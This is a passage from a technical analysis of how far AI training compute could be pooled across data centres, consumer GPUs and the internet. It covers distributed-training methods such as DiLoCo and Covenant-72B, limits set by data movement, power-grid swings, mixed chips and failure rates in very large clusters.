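The estimate for eight replicas is reasonable, though perhaps a little high for larger models, since the 2.4-billion-parameter result alone implies a factor of about 1.25. The estimate for 10,000 replicas is much less certain. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results gives about 9 instead of 6, and none of these experiments used more than eight replicas. With 10,000, each replica would process only a tiny share of every batch, which could cause problems that don't appear with eight.

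It is also unclear how far the penalty shrinks in larger models. It fell steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters, and the fitted curves implied that four replicas would beat data parallelism at 10 billion. In the run at that size, they did 0.3% worse, although Charles and colleagues had predicted the training settings instead of tuning them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google study of a version of DiLoCo that tolerates breakdowns, had more encouraging results. Models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on benchmarks with eight replicas as with data parallelism, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

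Meta has so far avoided the risk. Li and colleagues write that in practice they consider only methods that leave the training result unchanged, because other methods would complicate the work of the teams developing the models. A lab with good fibre has little reason to accept a worse model or harder debugging. But a group that must use whatever links exist could benefit from pooling if it needs 1.4 times as much computing power but gets five times as much.

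### Is there a limit to the size of a run?

Fast links between sites would not remove every limit, because even GPUs in the same building spend time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled what happens as developers add GPUs to a run that must finish in three months. Each GPU gets a smaller share of the calculation and eventually spends more time fetching and exchanging data than doing arithmetic. In their basic scenario, utilisation starts to fall when the run reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's summary gives the ceiling as 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take about 3.9 million H100e for 100 days at 30% utilisation.

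A developer could go past that point by accepting lower utilisation, but a second limit is firmer. Training happens in sequence, since each update needs the result of the one before, and each layer needs the output of the previous layer. Bigger models usually need more updates, so each update has to finish sooner. Eventually there isn't enough time for signals to pass between the GPUs, however many there are. Epoch AI expresses this as a limit on the number of parameters, N:

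N ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × number of layers × delay per exchange)

The 80 is the product of two assumed values, 20 training tokens per parameter and four exchanges per layer for each update. With three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times the training compute of Grok 4.

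The 10-gigawatt example's run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP seems to exceed the lower limit of 2 × 10²⁸. The main reason is that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows only with the cube root of the model's size. When Epoch AI put the faster growth from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* into their model, the point at which utilisation falls rose to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches raise the limit because they give each GPU more arithmetic to do between exchanges.

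The two studies also examined different parts of the problem. The 10-gigawatt example assumes that engineers have solved the difficulties of coordinating GPUs inside each data centre, and covers only whether the sites could keep up with each other. The ceiling comes largely from moving data within and between GPUs, wherever they are. So the example shows that distance need not prevent a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but it doesn't independently show that each site could sustain 30% utilisation.

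A surge the size of today's largest runs would stay well below the ceiling of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and even a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would reach only a quarter of it. The five largest sites in November 2026, with a combined 4.9 million H100e, could in theory perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, slightly above the ceiling. Pooling every accelerator in the world would exceed the ceiling roughly tenfold, so it would help only if very large batches work as well as the more optimistic formulas predict. Finishing the same run in one month instead of three would require three times as many chips working on each batch, and utilisation would start to fall at a smaller total FLOP.

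## Can small owners' machines be joined over the internet?

Yes, though the largest model trained this way, Covenant-72B, took about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Developers have reduced the data sent between machines so much that slow connections no longer rule out internet training, but they have not gathered nearly enough machines to match a leading lab.

### Why ordinary methods fail on home connections

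Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI worked out how long a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take to train if machines with such connections exchanged full gradients after every batch. Each exchange has to move 671 billion numbers of 32 bits, once out and once back:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

With about 235,000 updates, training would take around 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have only about 600 million weights.

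### Sending less data

In Streaming DiLoCo, machines exchange results less often and round the numbers they send. Machines can also send only the largest changes to the weights. The software usually stores what it left out and adds it to later updates, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send.

Covenant-72B combined all of these methods (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The software divided most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Because the machines also exchanged results only every 30 steps, total traffic fell more than 4,000-fold.

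These methods still require every participant to hold the whole model. The start-up Pluralis Research instead uses pipeline parallelism, so each machine holds only a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next machine. In Snewin's example in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, a 7.5-billion-parameter model reads about 4,000 tokens, and each transfer is 67 megabytes, which takes about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second. Pluralis designs the layers so that their output fits in a hundredth as many numbers, which cuts the transfer time to about 0.05 seconds.

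Splitting the layers works better for larger models. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data that machines send but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines have more to compute while the data travels.

Reinforcement learning needs even less traffic, because machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated attempts while a single Nvidia B200 trained the 8.3-billion-parameter model. After the B200 rounded its new weights to 8 bits, most were identical to the previous version, so it sent only the ones that had changed, which made each 9-gigabyte update about 110 times smaller. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate rose from 29% to 63%.

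### What have the projects produced?

The table compares four internet pre-training runs with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
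| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | not reported |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Prime Intellect, a start-up that runs a network for decentralised training, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers worked alone for about 38 minutes, then spent about 7 minutes exchanging results. The model was weak, but Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained in the ordinary way with a similar amount of computing power, so its weakness is little evidence against training over the internet.

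Lidin and colleagues found that Consilience 40B, a model from the start-up Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU, but they tested a checkpoint from an early run rather than a finished model. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the company's move to small comparison experiments to find better data and settings for its next models.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model. It slightly outscored Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the training compute, though it did worse on some other tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that users would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned" in 2026.

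Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but each participant needed a server with at least eight B200s. About 17 contributed at a time on average, and at least 70 took part in all. Their GPUs trained for 20 minutes between 70-second exchanges of updates, or about 94% of the time. The connections may have been faster than the paper's stated limit of 110 megabits per second, because at that speed a server would need more than two minutes, not 70 seconds, to upload its compressed update of about 16 gigabits. The limit may have applied to each GPU instead of each server.

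The largest reinforcement learning run over the internet that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025 was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, which were used to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took about four times as much computing power as updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say the cause might have been the reinforcement learning method rather than the use of scattered machines.

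### Were there larger runs in late 2026?

No training run conducted over the internet in the second half of 2026 is known to have come close to Covenant-72B's training compute. Pluralis's latest run, in September, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on only 62.4 billion tokens, according to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, which describes the run as a systems test. The run used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of Covenant-72B's total.

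Orion-100B, a mid-2026 project from the company Macrocosmos, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was barely trained. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that 48 A100s in five American data centres trained it for about two days on 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken more than three years. The run still shows that a model of this size can be split across machines connected over the internet.

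Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan, made after a governance crisis, to train a much larger model on the same part of the network. The model that appeared there in August had 8.6 billion parameters. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, it came from a 70-day contest in which each participant tried to improve the current best version, and each winning version became the new starting point. The model scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. But the participants worked separately instead of training together, so the contest does not show that their machines could have worked as one cluster.

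A single donation of computing power supported a larger open project than any of these networks did. In September 2026, a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife gave the open-science project Marin enough computing power to start training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives a target of 18 trillion tokens. Training on that many would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total.

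### What could consumer GPUs add?

The best evidence comes from the training of Pluralis-8B, which ran for 40 days in May and June 2026 and is reported in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders contributed 330 machines in all, with about 60 connected at a time, and Pluralis added 44 of its own. The combined pool had a peak speed equal to only about 40 H100s, and Pluralis's machines probably supplied more than half of that.

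The pool worked well for its size. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak speed as a comparable cluster of H100s, even though machines joined and left throughout. The training loss also stayed close to that of a run in a single cluster, but the comparison covered less than half of the training steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison cannot show how much the compression reduced quality.

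Memory limits what home computers can contribute. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes can train only about 1.5 billion weights. Splitting a model's layers across machines gets around this. Long points out in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Gradients and other values stored for training multiply that several times, but the layer can still fit on a good consumer card.

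Connection requirements exclude many more people. Pluralis required a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds, along with 80 gigabytes of system memory. In its tests, slower connections caused more failed exchanges. An earlier Pluralis run in 2025 accepted slower links and used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, but it processed only 36 billion tokens in over three weeks. Some machines in that run averaged their results with only a tenth of their peers.

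Many contributors to Pluralis-8B were probably not using home computers. The contributed machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is typical of a server, and 22% used the L40S, a data-centre GPU. Pluralis says its runs include cloud machines and GPUs from online marketplaces. The number of gaming GPUs worldwide is therefore a poor guide to what a network could recruit. Kryś and colleagues said in 2025 that policymakers still needed a precise estimate of how much consumer hardware could be pooled.

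Consumer cards can be good value without being pooled over the internet. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) describes 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming GPUs, and computing for the best one cost less than $6,900. For reinforcement learning, a home machine is useful only if it can hold a copy of the model. Miahi's model took up about 9 gigabytes. At the same precision, a 6-trillion-parameter model, like one SpaceXAI was training at Colossus 2, would take up about 6,000 gigabytes.

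### Could the networks grow large enough?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were growing fivefold a year but were about 1,000 times as large. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI did not expect that to happen this decade.

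The record since then supports its caution. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced runs of several times 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026, but no run of that size is known. The trend has always depended on a handful of runs, so one large project could restore it. But GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B, so the gap with frontier training has widened.

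Epoch AI thinks bandwidth probably won't be the final limit. INTELLECT-1 used fairly mild compression. Epoch AI estimates that with stronger compression, similar connections could have supported a model eight times as large, trained with 64 times as much computing power. Sending data while the GPUs kept working could increase the computing power by another factor of four. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still a thirtieth of the computing power used to train Grok 4. Going further would require faster connections or methods that developers have not yet combined at that scale.

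Finding enough hardware looks harder. At the speed Covenant-72B's participants achieved, matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 14,000 servers running at once, rather than the 17 it used. That is over 110,000 B200s, before allowing for the quality lost as the number of model copies grows. Epoch AI may have understated the hardware gap. It estimated the network's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 1/300 of what Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could deliver. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or 1/4,000 of the site's speed.

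To judge how large a network might become, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak in 2020, it had about 280,000 GPUs and ran at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If every operation went into training, 100 days at that speed would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run. At 30% utilisation, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Folding@home could give each volunteer a separate task, whereas machines training one model have to keep exchanging results.

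But GPUs have become much faster since 2020. The outside machines in the Pluralis-8B run had an average peak of roughly 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and training used about 20% of the peak speed in their part of the network. At that rate, 280,000 such machines could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly a third of Grok 4's total. Matching Grok 4 in that time would take about a million machines. Pluralis deliberately limited the number of places and might have attracted more interest with no limit, but it received requests from only 612 different internet addresses over its whole run, far fewer than a million.

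Bitcoin shows how much hardware a network can attract when it pays owners. Epoch AI valued Bitcoin's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The mining machines themselves couldn't train AI models, because they can do only the calculations that Bitcoin mining requires. To attract as much investment, a training network would need to offer owners similar rewards.

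Those rewards would have to be large. Cruz puts the cost of a server with eight B200s at about $50 an hour, so 14,000 of them would cost about $1.7 billion over 100 days. The work is also harder to check than Bitcoin mining, where anyone can verify a miner's answer almost instantly. Covenant-72B needed a scoring system to test whether a participant's update reduced the model's errors, and that system checked only a sample of participants and data each time.

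Using these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and keep growing rapidly for another three to six years. The upper end depends on payments to contributors on a scale that no training network has come near. Frontier runs would also keep growing in the meantime.

### The optimists' case

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, argues that a network of scattered machines could eventually have far more computing power than any company and therefore train the best models. He noted in 2024 that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times the power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. He also thinks scattered machines could use cheap local electricity and save on cooling, and that it matters little if each one is often idle as long as the whole network is fast.

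Companies have since built much of the computing capacity that Long thought only a network could gather. The world's 30–40 million operating H100e would draw 33–44 gigawatts at about 1.1 kilowatts each, the rate in OpenAI's data centres. That is roughly twice what Bitcoin drew in 2022. A network would now have to outbid these companies for chips. Long's point about idle machines is stronger for hardware people already own, since they would not have to earn back its purchase price.

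Cruz argues that splitting the layers lets people join with one GPU for $1.25 an hour instead of a $50-an-hour server. This makes it easier to take part, but it doesn't make the computing power cheaper. The 16 A100s that held one copy of Orion-100B cost $20 an hour and together have the peak speed of about five H100s, which works out to $4 per H100e-hour. The server's eight B200s cost less than $3 per H100e-hour.

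Most of the evidence for internet training comes from organisations with a commercial interest in it. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI, Pluralis and Macrocosmos all reported results from systems they had built themselves. 0G, which also has a decentralised AI network, compares its 107-billion-parameter demonstration with Covenant-72B, but describes the project as a training framework and not a finished model. *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) presents decentralised AI as a third competitor to the United States and China. Jake Brukhman's investment firm, CoinFund, backed Pluralis, according to Fortune (2025). The published models and technical details make many of these companies' results credible, but their forecasts deserve more doubt. Prime Intellect had aimed to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but it trained that year's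 INTELLECT-3 in a centralised cluster.

Epoch AI argues, against the optimists, that leading companies have little reason to train over the internet when they can afford more efficient data centres. Kryś and colleagues add that these companies can quickly adopt any useful method that the networks' developers invent. Epoch AI still expects internet training to matter for open models, which anyone can download. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would help small networks too, so their models might trail the frontier by less than the gap in computing power suggests.

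## Would power, mixed chips and breakdowns stand in the way?

Power shortages, mixed chips and breakdowns would slow a surge more than prevent it. Chips that stay where they are already have electricity and cooling, so a power shortage mainly affects plans to move them. Mixing different chips, or running 100,000 of them in step, can waste much of their combined speed unless the developer has software designed for it. Google has built software that deals with both problems, but has tested it mostly on small models and with simulated breakdowns.

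### Power for chips that stay and chips that move

A data centre that serves users already has a grid connection, transformers and cooling for its chips. Switching those chips to training may increase the site's power draw, but the owner does not have to apply for a new connection. This is a big advantage because power is now often harder to get than chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta powers one of its training sites and calls electricity the main bottleneck in the race to build advanced AI.

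About 180,000 relocated H100e would draw 200 megawatts. A US grid connection of that size takes over 55 months, so the chips would have to go somewhere with spare power.

Existing AI sites have little spare power. Meta's site has a 150-megawatt supply and 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in five buildings. Each of its main switchboards had an average of 160 kilowatts to spare, enough for about three more racks of 36 GPUs. On 13% of the switchboards, the margin was under 50 kilowatts, or roughly one rack. Moving some GPU racks to other parts of the site would have evened out the load, but Ardestani and colleagues rejected this as impractical because it meant re-laying a lot of fibre. Moving racks to another site would involve at least as much work.

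The wider grid has more room for flexible customers. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that existing spare capacity could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres that agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year, and a training run could easily pause for that long. That much power would run about 70 million H100e, more than anyone has yet built. But the capacity is spread across the country, and someone would still have to build the data centres and reach agreements with the utilities.

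On-site generators are a quicker option. xAI used hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power for the first stages of Colossus. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need about 220 megawatts for 100 days, so generators could power it if the owner could get them. Much larger projects would probably need a new gas pipeline or similar infrastructure. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

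### Why training makes a site's load swing

GPUs training one model calculate together, then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power drops by 80% almost instantly at each pause. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so if 100,000 paused at once, demand would fall by about 56 megawatts and jump back moments later. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports that the load also changes abruptly when a run starts, stops or fails.

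Grid operators have to balance supply and demand, but power plants can't follow such fast changes. Nvidia says plants take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

Regular swings in power demand are more dangerous than single jumps. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured a large training job and found that most of its swings repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). Long transmission lines and neighbouring generators have natural frequencies in that range, so a load that pulses at the same rate can build up oscillations in them. Pulses above about 7 a second can damage turbine shafts.

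A faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations of this kind in January 2019, and they stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. The disturbance at the plant was about 200 megawatts, which about 360,000 H100s would match if they paused together. The event caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce bigger swings. Pooling could add to the problem, because sites that train one model with ordinary data parallelism all pause at the same time, so their swings add up if they share a grid.

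Engineers have three main ways to smooth the load:

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filler calculations | Software gives the GPUs useless work during pauses | Under 3% of training speed at Meta and under 5% at Microsoft, plus wasted energy |
| Chip settings | The GB200 limits how fast its power changes and keeps it above a set floor | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with a high floor |
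| Storage in the racks | Batteries or capacitors charge during pauses and discharge during calculations | Extra hardware, but little wasted energy |

Filler calculations and chip settings suit a surge best because an operator can use them without installing anything. Meta turns on its filler software with a single setting, and the software completely removed the pulses on one very large cluster.

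Some utilities may require steadier power use than the chip settings can deliver. The GB200's settings still let its power vary by at least 20% of the maximum, so they would not be enough if a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts. *EasyRider* reports that some new data-centre projects have failed to win approval because of the instability that training can cause.

### Could a site built for inference cope?

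Inference produces a smoother load than training, because users send their requests at different times. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) used request data from Microsoft's cloud to simulate a facility with 240 servers, and its peak power was only 19% above the average. Racks seldom peak together, so owners can install more of them than the site could supply if they all ran at full power. *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes that inference sites have much more scope for this than training sites, because training uses nearly all the power available.

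If such a site switched to one synchronised run, all its racks would draw peak power at the same time and could overload the circuits. The owner could prevent this by capping the power of each GPU, with a fairly small loss of speed. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its training performance by 5%, and lowering it to 900 watts would reduce it by 12%. Ignoring the power used by other equipment, a site that capped its GB200s at 900 watts could therefore run a third more of them than at 1,200 watts, each at 88% of full speed.

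Training would also produce more heat over the day than inference would. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) predicts that inference sites will run well below capacity on average so that users don't have to wait, whereas a training run keeps the chips busy day and night.

The largest sites are the most likely to handle the power demands of training. xAI built Colossus 1 for training and Anthropic leased it mainly for inference, so it doesn't fit the assumption in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) that inference runs on small, separate, low-power systems. Meta's site can run either training or inference, and its engineers planned the power supply for pre-training because that is the most demanding use.

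Smaller sites in ordinary cloud regions could have more trouble. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), swings in power demand during training overwhelm local power lines and transformers designed for smooth industrial loads. A site built only for inference may also lack a fast enough internal network. Meta gives each GPU an 800-gigabit-per-second connection just for communicating with other GPUs, and the switches for that network use 8–9% of the site's power.

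### Why different chips don't simply add up

A developer can't simply run the same program on Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips, even though a total in H100e counts them together. Most developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, while Google, Amazon and Huawei supply different tools for their chips. To move a training run to another make, a developer must adapt the code, optimize the slowest calculations again for the new chips and check that the model still learns properly. Two makes working on the same model also need a common way to exchange results.

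Developers have published little about how long this takes. Some avoid much of the work by writing portable code from the start. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes training software that doesn't require users to write any CUDA code. The laboratory has used it on two supercomputers, Aurora, which has Intel GPUs, and Polaris, which has Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic already has software that assigns work to different makes of chip. A developer that had only ever used one make might spend longer porting its code than gathering the chips.

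Chips from the same maker can also be hard to combine if their speeds differ. An A100 is about 0.31 times as fast as an H100, so 1,000 of each add up to 1,310 H100e. But if every chip gets an equal share of the batch, the H100s finish early and wait for the A100s. The group then works at the pace of 2,000 A100s, or 620 H100e, which is slower than the 1,000 H100s would be on their own.

A developer can avoid this by giving slower chips less data. That works well if each kind of chip is in a separate group with its own copy of the model. It is harder when one group mixes different kinds, because chips in a group have to exchange results during every layer.

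Even identical chips can run at different speeds. Ardestani and colleagues explain that reducing the power of a single GPU can slow an entire training job. When a circuit at Meta's site nears its limit, the control software therefore reduces power slightly on many GPUs instead of sharply on a few.

Memory determines how many chips each copy of the model needs. At 16 bytes per weight, training a model with 2 trillion weights takes 32 terabytes of memory, before counting intermediate results. That would fill 400 H100s or about 230 H200s. A developer using both would have to divide the model differently for each type.

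Large fleets fall well short of their rated speed even when all the chips are the same. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Meta in which 98,000 H100s trained a model with several trillion parameters. Each GPU performed about 450 trillion useful operations per second, which is 23% of its 8-bit peak or 45% of its 16-bit peak. At that speed, the fleet would need about 130 days to match Grok 4's training compute, even if nothing broke.

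### How often would something break?

The more chips a run uses, the more often one of them fails:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have a failure about every five minutes, and a cluster of a million will have one about every 32 seconds.

Assuming that each GPU causes a failure once a year is pessimistic. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or about one every 3.4 years per GPU. At that rate, a million GPUs would have a failure about every 1.8 minutes. A regular job on 32,000 of Meta's GPUs was interrupted less often, at 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, that would be about one interruption every 50 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

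In ordinary training, one failure stops every GPU. The software finds a replacement, reconnects the machines, reloads the last saved copy of the model and resumes training. Meta lost 3–5% of its training time this way with 32,000 GPUs. With about 100,000 GPUs, a restart took up to ten minutes, partly because reconnecting them took 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. A cluster that lost ten minutes out of every 18 would spend 44% of its time training.

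Meta's solution was to divide the 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. If one group fails, the other 11 continue while it recovers. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that everything would stop for three minutes and that the 11 groups would then train for the remaining seven minutes of the repair:

useful time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The three-minute figure seems to depend on two software fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. When the engineers deliberately stopped a group, the delays added up to nearly five minutes, which would give about 72%. Meta's power-smoothing software caused 45 seconds of that. The team had enough GPUs for only one short test at this scale, so all these percentages are rough.

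Breakdowns could make a training run much longer. The 130 days needed to match Grok 4 would become about 300 days with ordinary restarts, or 165 days if Meta's method achieved 80% efficiency. Newer chips would also help. Ardestani and colleagues expected a GB200 to do 2.4 times the work of an H100, so about 41,000 could replace the whole fleet. If each were as reliable as an H100, failures would be less than half as frequent.

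Some faults are harder to find than a chip that stops working. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from faulty calculations to seven servers, and some investigations took days. A newly pooled fleet could contain many such servers that its operator doesn't yet know about.

### How Google's Decoupled DiLoCo works

In April 2026, Google introduced a method that lets most of a training run continue when part of it fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* builds on the earlier DiLoCo methods, in which groups of chips exchange results less often but still have to wait for each other. The new version removes most of the waiting:

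1. The chips form several groups, called learners. Each has its own copy of the model and trains on its own data at its own speed.
2. The software divides the model into 24 parts. At each step, the learners send one part to a central program, the synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors.
3. The synchroniser needs results from only a minimum number of learners, the quorum. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more.
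4. It combines the results, giving more weight to learners that have done more work, and sends the updated part back to all of them.
5. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current model from a healthy one and rejoins.

Google set the quorum to one in most of its experiments, so a single working learner could keep the run going. The weight of each learner depends on how much it has done since its last update:

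weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

For example, a learner that processed 12 million tokens in three steps, or 4 million per step, would have a weight of 12 × 4 = 48. One that processed 8 million tokens in four steps, or 2 million per step, would have a weight of 8 × 2 = 16. The first would therefore count three times as much. The formula gives more weight to learners that process more data in total and in each step.

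Another problem is that the learners' updates point in such different directions that they partly cancel out when averaged in the usual way. The average of 16 updates is only about a quarter as long as each one. Google therefore averages the directions and lengths separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7% to 54.5% on text tests and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image tests.

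### What Google simulated and what it ran

The next table shows the share of time spent on useful training in Google's simulations, assuming each chip fails once a year. "Elastic" training pauses to reorganise, then continues without the failed chips.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
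| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

With 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo achieved 88%, compared with 58% for elastic training. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27% for ordinary data parallelism, which makes the gap look larger. At 150,000 chips, closer to the size of today's largest known runs, the gain over elastic training is only ten percentage points.

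The researchers produced these results by generating schedules of failures for hypothetical fleets and applying them to real training runs on thousands of chips, not a million. They assumed that the system could reorganise itself in tens of seconds, whereas Meta's restarts took minutes. Slower recovery would lower the percentages for every method.

Google trained real models, including one with 5 billion parameters that learned from a trillion tokens under the failure schedule for 1.2 million chips. This model averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 69.7% for one trained with elastic training, and did slightly worse on image tests. After further training, it did worse than a model trained without failures on a test of general knowledge (18.3% against 21.4%) but better on mathematics (28.7% against 23.8%). The largest model Google tested on benchmarks had 9 billion parameters, far below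 frontier size.

According to Douillard, Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across real data centres in four US regions, over connections of only 2–5 gigabits per second, and training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. The announcement doesn't include the number of chips or the length of the run, so it is better evidence that the method works over slow links than that it works at frontier scale.

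### Mixed and borrowed chips

Google also tested the method on two kinds of TPU, v6e and v5p, though one passage of the paper names v5e instead of v6e. The slowest of the eight learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further speed differences. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model in three ways:

| Synchroniser setting | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
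| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Wait for only one | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one, then briefly for others | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Not waiting at all kept the chips busy but produced a much worse model. The short extra wait restored the quality without leaving the chips idle. But both kinds of chip were Google's own, so the test did not involve software from different makers. EuroHPC describes a project that would be a harder test, because it aims to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a mix of supercomputers and company-owned GPUs across Europe.

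In another experiment, Google added chips that were available for only part of the run, as inference chips might be at night. It started with four learners and added between one and 12 more during a simulated daily cycle. Google kept the total amount of training fixed, so the extra chips could speed up the run but not add to the training.

| Extra learners | Training time with Decoupled DiLoCo | Training time with data parallelism |
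|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 107% |
| 2 | 83% | 109% |
| 4 | 75% | 102% |
| 12 | 62% | 80% |

The percentages compare each run with one that used the same method and no extra chips. With data parallelism, borrowing a few chips made training slower, because adding them took more time than they saved. Decoupled DiLoCo saved time in every case, and model quality hardly changed.

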